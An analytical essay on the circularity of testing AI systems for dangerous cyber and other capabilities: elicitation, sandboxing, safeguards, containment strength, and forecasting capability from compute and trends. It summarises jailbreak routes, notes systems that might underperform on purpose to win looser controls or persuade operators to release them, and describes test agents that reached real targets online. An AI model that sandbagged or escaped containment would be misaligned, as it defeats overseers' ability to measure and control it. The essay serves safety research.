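# Why measuring an AI system's capability before deployment is circular, and the proposed ways out

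## What a capability test is and why it has to run the model

A capability test, also called an evaluation, is a set of tasks used to find out whether an AI system can do a particular thing, and how well. The companies that build the largest AI models run these tests before they release a new one, and so do a few outside bodies, some of them governmental. Many of the tests cover harmless abilities, such as algebra. Others cover abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers rely on those results when they decide whether to release a model and with what protections.

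A test of the second kind has to run the model and let it use the ability. Whether that is safe depends on how strong the ability is, which is what the test is meant to measure. Nobody can learn this without running the model, because of how these models get their abilities.

### Where the abilities come from

Programmers write the instructions that ordinary software follows, but a general-purpose AI model learns from data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey guided by over 100 experts, describes the process. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's small processing units. After weeks or months of adjustment, the weights more or less are the model. A second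 stage, post-training, refines it further, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics or working code.

Developers aim for some abilities, but nobody writes a list of everything the finished model can do, and some of its abilities come as a surprise. A model trained on virology papers, for example, may have become better at helping with dangerous biology. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, based their early case for this kind of testing on the same point, that a developer can end up with a model that is good at deception, cyberattack or weapons design without having sought those skills.

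Researchers cannot yet reliably tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights, such as whether it can write a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw. A model has billions or trillions of weights and spreads any one piece of information across a great many of them. Researchers have methods for tracing what goes on inside, but Bengio and colleagues report that these need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them carelessly. Outside clues, such as how much computing power went into training, only support a guess, so someone has to run the model to find out.

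Running the model can also miss capabilities. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials, mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. The system presumably had the knowledge all along, and earlier testers hadn't tried the conditions that brought it out.

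### Capability as a disposition

Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. It consists in what would happen under certain conditions, which may never arise. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile, although it isn't breaking, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. We can't see that the glass is fragile just by looking at it, as we can see that an apple is red.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the capabilities of AI systems are dispositions, like the fragility of glass. It expresses the relation as *p(v | π, θ)*, the probability of a behaviour *v* given the relevant features of the situation, *π*, and the system's inner properties, *θ*. To measure fragility, a tester keeps the glass the same, varies the force, and records how often it shatters. To measure a capability for cyberattack, a tester keeps the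 model the same and varies how many steps the attack takes, how unfamiliar the flaw is, and how much specialist knowledge the job requires. The tester can then plot success against difficulty, which is more informative than an average over whatever tasks were available.

A *capability* is what a system can do when someone prompts it well, gives it tools and gets it to try, such as breaking into a server on request. A *propensity* is what a system tends to do unprompted, such as breaking into a server when the user only asked it to fix a bug. The formula is the same for both, but the features that matter for a propensity are incentives, such as whether the request makes the harm sound justified or whether there are signs that somebody is watching. Voudouris and colleagues treat the two as conceptually independent, which seems right, since a very able system might almost never attack anything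 unasked and a weak one might try constantly and fail. Testers need to know about both, and a test of one doesn't measure the other.

A factory can smash a few glasses to learn how much force a glass withstands, but some AI capabilities are too dangerous to test this way. Voudouris and colleagues point out that nobody can responsibly ask a system to design a viable virus, or to plan an effective attack on critical infrastructure, just to see what happens. A system might be able to work out a harmful chemical synthesis and never show it, because the ability would appear only under conditions that are unsafe to create.

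To get round this problem, Voudouris and colleagues propose testing models on harmless tasks that share the structure of the dangerous ones and then extrapolating, as engineers estimate a material's strength without pulling it until it breaks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests the most advanced models, already does something similar. It explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it uses stand-ins where a direct test would be dangerous, and then has to check with subject experts that the stand-ins are good ones. That check is hard because, as Voudouris and colleagues concede, AI models have no equivalent of engineers' mature theory of what makes steel fail. They call finding features that the harmless and dangerous tasks share the primary scientific challenge.

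Finding a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task is easier in some fields than in others. A biology test can consist of written questions about laboratory work, so no one has to grow any organisms. In cyber the stand-in is much closer to the real thing, because a model that breaks into a practice network runs actual attack code against actual computers. The practice network differs from a real one mainly in who owns it and how well it is defended.

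### One cyber test from start to finish

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a fairly typical account of a cyber test on such a model.

The simpler tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the tester hides a "flag" on a target computer and the model has to find a weakness, exploit it and retrieve the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. The harder task was to attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that human experts would need 20 hours. The testers explicitly directed the model to attack, so the test measured its capability and not whether it would attack unasked.

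A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To attack a network, it needs a *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, so the model can search a network for open entry points rather than only describe how to, as it would in a chat window. Testers run the model and harness in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment such as a practice network with no route to the internet, so that an attack reaches only machines set up for the test. This isolation failed in several tests in 2026. It also prevents the system from doing some things it could do with access to the outside world.

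Then there are the *safeguards*. These are trained refusals and filters, such as a filter that blocks a request for working attack code. A tester who leaves them on may end up measuring mostly how often the model declines. The AI Security Institute therefore asks developers for a "helpful only" version of the model, one without the usual training to be harmless, alongside the version meant for the public. It also asks to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off, and to train the model further. (It does not say which version of Mythos Preview it used.)

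The institute gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt on the simulated network. It was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

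Such scores show a minimum for the model's ability but don't firmly establish a maximum, because they were still rising when the token budget ran out. Mythos Preview failed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint (a saved version of the same model) solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. However, these networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has a way in.

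Testers often report the result as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. The AI Security Institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies to tasks like the institute's own and to a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of the limit for the simulated networks. The institute keeps the limit low so that it can compare models over the years, and it acknowledges that the estimate understates what the models can do.

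The decision comes last, and it depends on *capability thresholds*, the levels of capability at which developers' own policies require stronger protection. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems with no human involved, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach that level, and wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections as a result. These include stricter isolation, encryption of the saved model and monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

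Deciding whether a score crosses a threshold usually takes some judgement. OpenAI's threshold refers to well-protected real systems, but a practice network without defenders is not well protected or real. The AI Security Institute would like testers to decide in advance which results count as crossing a threshold, but it described this as a longer-term ambition.

### Why testers want the maximum

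A capability test judges a model with its protections off, even though the public will only use it with them on, because filters hide an ability without removing it. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a fragile glass, which stays fragile inside a protective box. A hard enough shake will still break the glass. For example, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the released version of Astra blocks the creation of exploits, yet the model scores 100% on ExploitBench, which tests that skill.

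Bengio and colleagues describe users who get past safeguards by rephrasing a request, translating it into a language that was rare in the training data, or splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces. A model's typical behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker who puts in effort can get it to do. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it has harmful aims of its own.

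*Elicitation* is the work of getting a system to show its full capability. A tester might rewrite the instructions, add tools, allow more computing time, or train the model on similar tasks. A model that fails to break into a practice server on a small token budget may well succeed on one forty times larger. The AI Security Institute does all of these things and still says it is far from being able to claim that its results are close to a model's full capability, even leaving aside the worry that a system might underperform on purpose. Elicitation can also overstate capability if testers tune their methods on the tasks they later score, so they use separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

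The meaning of "maximum" also depends on the threat. If the concern is a malicious beginner, the institute would have the prompts reflect a beginner's limited knowledge, since expert prompts would show how dangerous the model is in the hands of experts. A high score with the safeguards off isn't enough to predict harm, which also depends on how well the safeguards hold, so the institute asks for the public version too.

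To find a model's maximum capability, the tester removes its refusals, gives it tools, perhaps trains it further, and directs it to attack something. During the test, that system may be more dangerous than anything the developer plans to release. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that evaluators' work might produce systems that pose higher risks than the ones they started with, and that these systems need protection that matches the higher risk.

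### What "before deployment" leaves out

*Deployment* means putting a system to use on real tasks, whether for a company's customers or within the company. People who talk about testing a model before deployment usually mean before customers can use it. But Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. A model that writes code for the company's own engineers is already acting on real machines with whatever abilities it has. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that internal use, notably as a coding assistant for AI researchers, could itself require testing for dangerous capabilities first.

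Even that might come late. In the reward-based part of post-training, the model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the developer's software reinforces whatever succeeds. If the tasks involve programming, the model is already writing and running programs during training. For this sort of reason, Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing at regular intervals during training, and studying weaker models beforehand for early warning signs. Without such checks, a model could first use a dangerous skill in an ordinary training exercise that nobody had set up as a test.

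## The circular argument, and how strict the circle is

The difficulty with testing a dangerous capability fits into four premises:

1. To decide whether to release a system, and with what protections, the developer has to know what the system can do.
2. To find that out, somebody has to get the system to use the capability.
3. Doing so is safe only if the containment, meaning the limits on what the system can reach or affect during the test, is strong enough for the capability.
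4. To make the containment strong enough, the developer has to know what the system can do.

So the developer needs the test's result to run the test safely. The argument has no standard statement, but people who work on AI safety have defended each premise, mostly separately.

### Where the premises come from

Developers' policies already work as the first premise describes. When OpenAI decided in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber, its policy required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also built their safety plans around capability tests.

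Barnett and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also state the second premise, and add that developers sometimes don't know what a system can do even after testing it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called predicting a model's abilities before training it "a fun guessing game". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise states that testers have to elicit the dangerous capabilities to assess certain hazards.

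This premise is slightly too strong, because testers can sometimes use a harmless stand-in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Stand-ins give less protection in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested whether Astra could build working attacks from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During the test, the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws without being asked.

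The third premise appears in Mckernon and Shovelain's *Improving the safety of AI evals*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis. They compare AI tests with airport security tests, in which people try to smuggle things past the guards. Those people are on the airport's side and won't exploit the weaknesses they find. Testers can't assume this about an AI system, so an escape attempt prompted as an exercise could turn into a real escape. Mckernon and Shovelain would accept tests of adversarial systems if containment is guaranteed and testers take some other precautions, such as not publishing the results.

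The best source for the fourth premise, and for something close to the whole circle, is *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016). The paper argues that the right containment policy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the range of things a person can, depends on how intelligent the developers think the system might be. Past some level, an untrusted system shouldn't have two-way conversations, since it might talk an operator into letting it out. Past a higher level, the operators should be careful even with its log files. Yet testing is the main way to study how intelligent the system is, so "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves."

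Babcock and colleagues illustrate this with an AGI trained to get high scores at Super Mario Brothers, whose developers only want to know how well it plays. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and reach a score of 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in the game's four-byte score field. A capable enough system might find those bugs too. If the software around the game stored the score in a wider field, the system might then break into the host computer to raise it further.

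OpenAI faced a milder version of this situation with Astra. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It introduced stricter controls, including isolated testing environments and restricted network access, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. So some of that work had been done under weaker controls than OpenAI now thought the model needed.

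The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a worse incident in July 2026, when agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

### The argument in symbols

A little notation, which doesn't come from any of these authors, makes it easier to see where the argument could give way. Let *c* be the system's true capability and *k* the strength of the containment, both on the same scale, so that *k* is the highest capability the containment would hold. The test is safe only if

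*c* ≤ *k*.

The tester chooses *k* but doesn't know *c*, and was hoping to learn *c* from the test.

Treating *c* and *k* as single numbers is a simplification. A container that would stop a skilled hacker might not stop a skilled manipulator, so the inequality has to hold for every ability that could get the system out. Testers don't know *k* exactly either, and they have a reason to keep it low, because strict containment can hide part of *c*. A model without internet access can't fetch the tools it might use in a real attack. OpenAI, whose models were among those in the institute's July test, says the institute allowed internet access so that agents could find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's.

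To run the test responsibly, the tester needs some reason to think that *c* ≤ *k*. The tester can find a ceiling on *c* from evidence other than the test, such as the computing power used in training or the scores of earlier models. If that evidence doesn't give a comfortable ceiling, the tester can assume *c* is the highest value not yet ruled out, and keep the protections at that level even if the score comes back low. The remaining option is to limit the harm whatever *c* is, for instance by keeping anything valuable out of the system's reach. Without any of these, the tester is only hoping that *c* ≤ *k*. This also applies to testing in small steps, where each step relies on a ceiling from the steps before it.

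*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of limiting harm whatever *c* is. It discusses a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, for an AI agent that writes code. If the model can underperform on purpose, every claim about its capability carries an error that nobody can measure, so the safety case relies on controls that don't depend on such claims. The detection system examines the code the agent produces, and the physical safeguards work the same way however capable the agent is. This seems sensible, but a good enough programmer can write malicious code that looks innocent, so the detection system isn't fully independent of the agent's capability and has a *k* of its own.

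### Other circles nearby

Even a perfectly contained test can be circular in other ways that affect whether anyone should believe the score. One is that the system under test can influence the result. Babcock and colleagues expect that a system that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested. If a low score on hacking leads to looser controls, a system that wants looser controls has a reason to score low. To trust the score, the tester has to know that the system tried, and most of the evidence for that is more of the system's own behaviour.

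The judge can also be a source of error when it is an AI system, like the automated monitors OpenAI uses to read Astra's reasoning and interrupt risky activity. If the judge is the same kind of system as the one it judges, the two may share blind spots. Somebody has to test the judge, and if that takes another AI judge, somebody has to test that one too.

Some authors use "circular" for a different claim, that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) change the ability they measure. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that every benchmark embodies some theory of what the ability is, and that researchers treat a good score as the ability itself, build systems that score well, and eventually define the ability as whatever the benchmark detects. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from contamination, where test questions leak into the training data. It also differs from Goodhart's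 law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. Goodhart's law assumes that the thing being measured stays fixed and the measure fails to track it, whereas Kalaitzidis thinks the thing being measured changes too.

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, make a related argument about government oversight. Developers compete on the tests, so they learn what the evaluators look for, much as Volkswagen wrote software that recognised an emissions test and cut the car's emissions only while the test ran. They even claim that models learn from an evaluation while it is still going on. In an ordinary capability test, however, the model's weights usually stay fixed and change only in training.

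Both arguments are about what scores come to mean over years of development, so they would apply even to a benchmark for something harmless like translation. The four premises are about whether it is safe to run a test once, which would still be a problem if the test were perfect and nobody had trained for it. Kalaitzidis also wants benchmarks that can tell a system with the real mechanism from one that gets the same results by a shortcut. That distinction matters less for dangerous abilities, because breaking into a hospital's network is harmful even if the system does it by a shortcut.

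### What a score can and can't bound

Suppose the test goes ahead and nothing goes wrong. The developer now has a score that gives a lower bound on *c*, but the containment and the release decision both require an upper bound.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why a test doesn't establish an upper limit on a model's capability. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but when a model fails, the testers may simply not have found the right prompts, tools or training. For example, on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Google's Project Zero team then gave the same model a better harness in its Naptime project. The model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single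 attempt, and 100% when it could try several times.

A model can also learn missing skills during a task from the material it is given. A model that narrowly fails every component of an attack might therefore look safe and still carry out the whole attack. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that protections must cover capabilities beyond those the model has demonstrated, and that nobody can be certain how far beyond.

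The lower bound on a model's capability is more reliable than the upper bound, but it can still be wrong. A model can pass a test because it saw the answers in training. OpenAI put together its newer set of V8 flaws because it was worried about this with the original benchmark. Passing practice tasks also doesn't establish how the model would do on real tasks, which don't come from a standard set.

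*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a view from the researcher Luca Righetti that looks like the opposite, but it concerns tests that are easier than the harm itself. He holds that a model that fails such a test for a dangerous capability is likely to be safe in that respect, while a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon, so a model that can't answer the questions probably can't help with the weapon.

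That inference is sound if success on the easy task is necessary for success on the dangerous one and the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart spell out the first condition in *Declare and Justify*. For weak models, both conditions are often plausible. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write code with complicated back doors. Their claim that a failed test is not, by itself, strong evidence of inability therefore seems too sweeping for easy tests and weak models. But Righetti's reassurance holds only until models start passing the easy tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that result puts no upper limit on its ability.

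How good the ceiling has to be depends on the threat. If the developer is worried about misuse, the testers only need to be better than the attackers at drawing out the capability. They have some advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, provided that nobody steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state. If the developer is worried about a system that acts on its own, the testers would need to get close to the true *c*, because the system might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

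### The computability argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program *R* and input *D*, whether running *R* on *D* would harm humans. The procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), must not harm anyone itself, so it has to work out what the program would do while cut off from the outside world. This result might seem to make the circle unbreakable.

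The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program *T* and input *I*, someone can write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful if *T* stops. This new program harms people exactly when *T* stops. If Harm existed, anyone could use it on the new program to find out whether *T* stops, for every *T* and *I*. Turing showed that this is impossible, so Harm doesn't exist.

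Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, by assuming that it can run any program and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world. They also invoke Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any property that some programs have and others lack, such as being superintelligent. The theorem therefore counts against a general method for measuring capability as well as one for predicting harm.

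But the theorem is about methods that work for all programs, and a tester has only one system to assess. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints one sentence and stops is perfectly predictable. Alfonseca and colleagues accept much of this. They note that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety, and that in practice the error rate can, at best, be very small but not zero. They also note limits on using one AI to guarantee that another is safe, but these limits are a problem for AI judges only if a guarantee is required.

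CSER also suggests that engineers could build AI systems that don't run arbitrary programs. This doesn't help much with cyber tests, where the tester gives the model a computer and lets it run whatever code it writes. The more relevant point is that a test ends. The halting problem is unsolvable because a program might run forever, but whether a program does something within a fixed number of steps is decidable, because one can run it for that many steps and look. With an AI model, though, that means running the test, which again requires *c* ≤ *k*, so the practical circle doesn't depend on undecidability.

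Containment also doesn't have to involve prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues define it as stopping the machine whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans and letting it act otherwise, so their container has to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Disconnecting a computer from the network blocks harmful and harmless traffic alike, so no prediction is needed. They are right that total isolation would lose the system's benefits, but a tester might accept that loss for the length of a test.

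### How people calibrated the first thermometers

The history of the thermometer is probably the best reason to think people can work their way out of circles like this. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang examines how scientists tested whether thermometers were reliable without relying on one they already knew to be good.

To mark a scale on a thermometer, its maker needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling water is an obvious candidate. But according to NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, Chang cautions that the maker has to be sure the fixed points are fixed. Checking that seems to take a thermometer.

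Measuring temperatures between the fixed points raises a similar problem. Thermometers filled with different liquids can agree at 0 and 100 degrees but disagree in the middle. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26, according to a table of Chang's in the NYU notes. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that scientists had to know which substance expands evenly to know which thermometer to trust, but they couldn't tell whether a substance expands evenly without a thermometer they already trusted.

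The French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the nineteenth century without an unquestionable starting point. He compared thermometers of the same kind with each other and rejected the kinds that disagreed among themselves. Agreement also mattered for measuring very high temperatures. Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics preferred other methods. In a passage that NYU quotes, Chang argues that each of those methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Chang calls the general pattern "epistemic iteration". The HPS Podcast, which interviewed him, describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it.

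An AI developer could try the same thing: make a rough estimate of *c*, build containment with a safety margin, run a test and correct the estimate. But this worked for thermometers partly because a bad reading did no harm beyond wasting some time, and the experimenter could take another. If *c* turns out to be greater than *k*, the test may cause the harm that the developer wanted to prevent.

Thermometer makers also had a fixed target. The boiling point of water hasn't changed since Regnault's day, while developers keep releasing new AI models. Barnett and Thiergart warn in *Declare and Justify* that there may not be many generations of models before they become dangerous, which would leave forecasters little time to build a track record.

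Agreement between tests is only reassuring if they don't share a fault. Gasser and colleagues give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope. NASA launched it in 1990 with a main mirror that was out of shape by just over two microns, and sent a repair mission in 1993. Badly calibrated instruments had confirmed the mirror's shape before launch, and nobody had made an effective independent check. Two capability tests could similarly agree because they use the same inadequate harness.

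Successive correction can still work for dangerous capabilities while the errors are small. AISI found no evidence that its July test did real-world harm, and it is now tightening its network controls and adding live monitoring. But it says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A more capable system might leave the testers unable to correct anything, so the first estimate of *c* has to be much more accurate than the first thermometer was.

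## Estimating the capability before the first run

Before running a dangerous test, a tester needs other evidence to set an upper limit on *c*, the system's true capability. This evidence is called an *external anchor* because it doesn't depend on the test. Developers can look at how much computing power went into training, how earlier or smaller models performed, how the new model does on milder tasks, and what its training data left out. All of this evidence is indirect, and each kind has failed or could fail in a different way.

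### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. A developer can work it out before training even starts. A common rule of thumb for language models is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The largest of Meta's Llama 3 models has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

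Some laws use this number to decide which models need scrutiny. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can dispute this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. The largest Llama 3 model is therefore above the European threshold and below the American ones. In its first year, the AI Security Institute also chose which models to test partly by their compute, and acknowledged that it could miss risky systems this way.

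The justification for estimating capability before the first run is that performance tends to rise with compute in a regular way, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. In 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Training methods presumably didn't improve much in that time, so compute explains most of the differences between the models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to these models and used it to predict how much better OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the prediction.

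OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5, broke the pattern. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but still beat it on many useful tasks, including coding and search, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they found ways to teach models to reason at length during post-training, which let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could match one that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The tenfold figure is rough and depends on the benchmark.

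GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but was better at programming. A developer who assumed in early 2025 that any model with less training compute than GPT-4.5 must be less capable would have built containment for a model weaker at programming than GPT-5. Other models also improved without much extra compute. Epoch AI notes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

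It also isn't obvious which compute to count. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, but thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if one includes the experiments leading up to it. A developer can also use a large model to write training text for a small one, and it's unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that trained the large one. The total also leaves out compute used after training, although models can often do much more when allowed more tokens.

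Barnett and Thiergart conclude that forecasters need to track everything that improves models, including architecture, data quality and training methods. They think this may be feasible if developers are required to report them honestly. But forecasters would still have to turn this information into a prediction, and nobody has a formula like 6*ND* for the effect of a new training method.

### Extrapolating from earlier models

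Another approach is to take the scores of earlier models and extend the trend. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of doing this. The one they chose for their forecasts has two steps. The first predicts a model's general ability from its release date, with a straight line:

*z* = *cx* + *d*

Here *x* is the date, *c* and *d* are constants (this *c* isn't the capability), and *z* is the model's Elo rating, a score like a chess player's. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The second step converts the rating into a benchmark score *y*:

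*y* = σ(*ez* + *f*)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and *e* and *f* are constants fitted to the data. The S shape makes sense because weak models get almost everything wrong, strong models get almost everything right, and scores rise fastest in between.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested the methods on 38 models. They fitted each method to the older models only, predicted the scores of the newer ones, and compared the predictions with the real scores. The chosen method, which starts from a model's release date, had a typical error of 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points. Predicting scores directly from training compute gave an error of 0.119, and going from compute to Elo to score gave 0.197. Release date probably predicts better than compute because it also captures the steady improvement in training methods, which a count of operations leaves out.

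They then forecast how well models would do by January 2026 on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. They expected 55% with a simple harness and 66% with the best public ones. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, they expected 54% and 87%. The harness can make a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with their simple harness and 62% with the best public one. The two Cybench forecasts are closer together, probably because people had put much less work into improving results on that benchmark, so 66% may understate what models could score with a better harness.

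Using this kind of forecast as a ceiling has three problems. An average error of ten points counts overestimates and underestimates equally, but only an underestimate leaves the containment too weak. The S-curve also flattens out at 100%, so it can't distinguish a model that just manages every task from one that could do far harder ones. Finally, the method leaves out the gains from letting models compute for longer on each answer, so Pimpale and colleagues warn that it "might thus be too conservative." They mean that the forecast may be too low, whereas someone building a sandbox needs a forecast that errs on the high side.

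Rare behaviours call for a different extrapolation, from a few requests to very many. If a model gives dangerous chemistry advice once in ten million requests, a test with ten thousand will probably miss it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that each request in a small test would produce the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest probability in the set grows predictably as the set gets larger, and used this to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. This seems useful for deciding how widely to release a model, but it's less useful before the first run, because estimating the probabilities requires running the model.

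### A trend that broke twice

The cyber tests at the AI Security Institute show how badly a reasonable extrapolation can go wrong. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If the doubling time is *T* months, task length grows in a year by a factor of

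2^(12/*T*).

Growth over a year is about 2.8-fold with *T* = 8 and about 5.9-fold with *T* = 4.7. So a developer who built protections in November to last a year, allowing for 2.8-fold growth, would have learned three months later that the protections needed to allow for about twice that.

The February estimate looked fairly solid. Leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or yearly growth between 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI agents, implied a similar 4.2 months for software tasks. Then the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both did substantially better than either trend predicted. The range from 4.1 to 5.0 months shows only how much the fit depends on each past model, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the next model won't follow the trend at all.

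The institute put the 80% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. By May 2026 the institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six of its longest tasks on every attempt, under the same token limit. Each of those tasks takes an expert at least eight hours, which is 30 times as long as 16 minutes, or nearly five doublings. By a rough calculation, five doublings should take about two years at 4.7 months each, or more than three years at 8 months each, but only about eight months passed between Sonnet 4.5's release and the institute's report on Mythos Preview.

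This calculation is rough. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at cyber tasks when it came out, six tasks is a very small sample, and the institute has timed only a few human experts on them. The institute also lacks tasks long enough to show where Mythos Preview starts to fail. It calls its curve an imperfect model, not a prediction. But a developer who must decide in advance how strong to make a sandbox needs a prediction, and would probably use the curve as one because nothing better is available.

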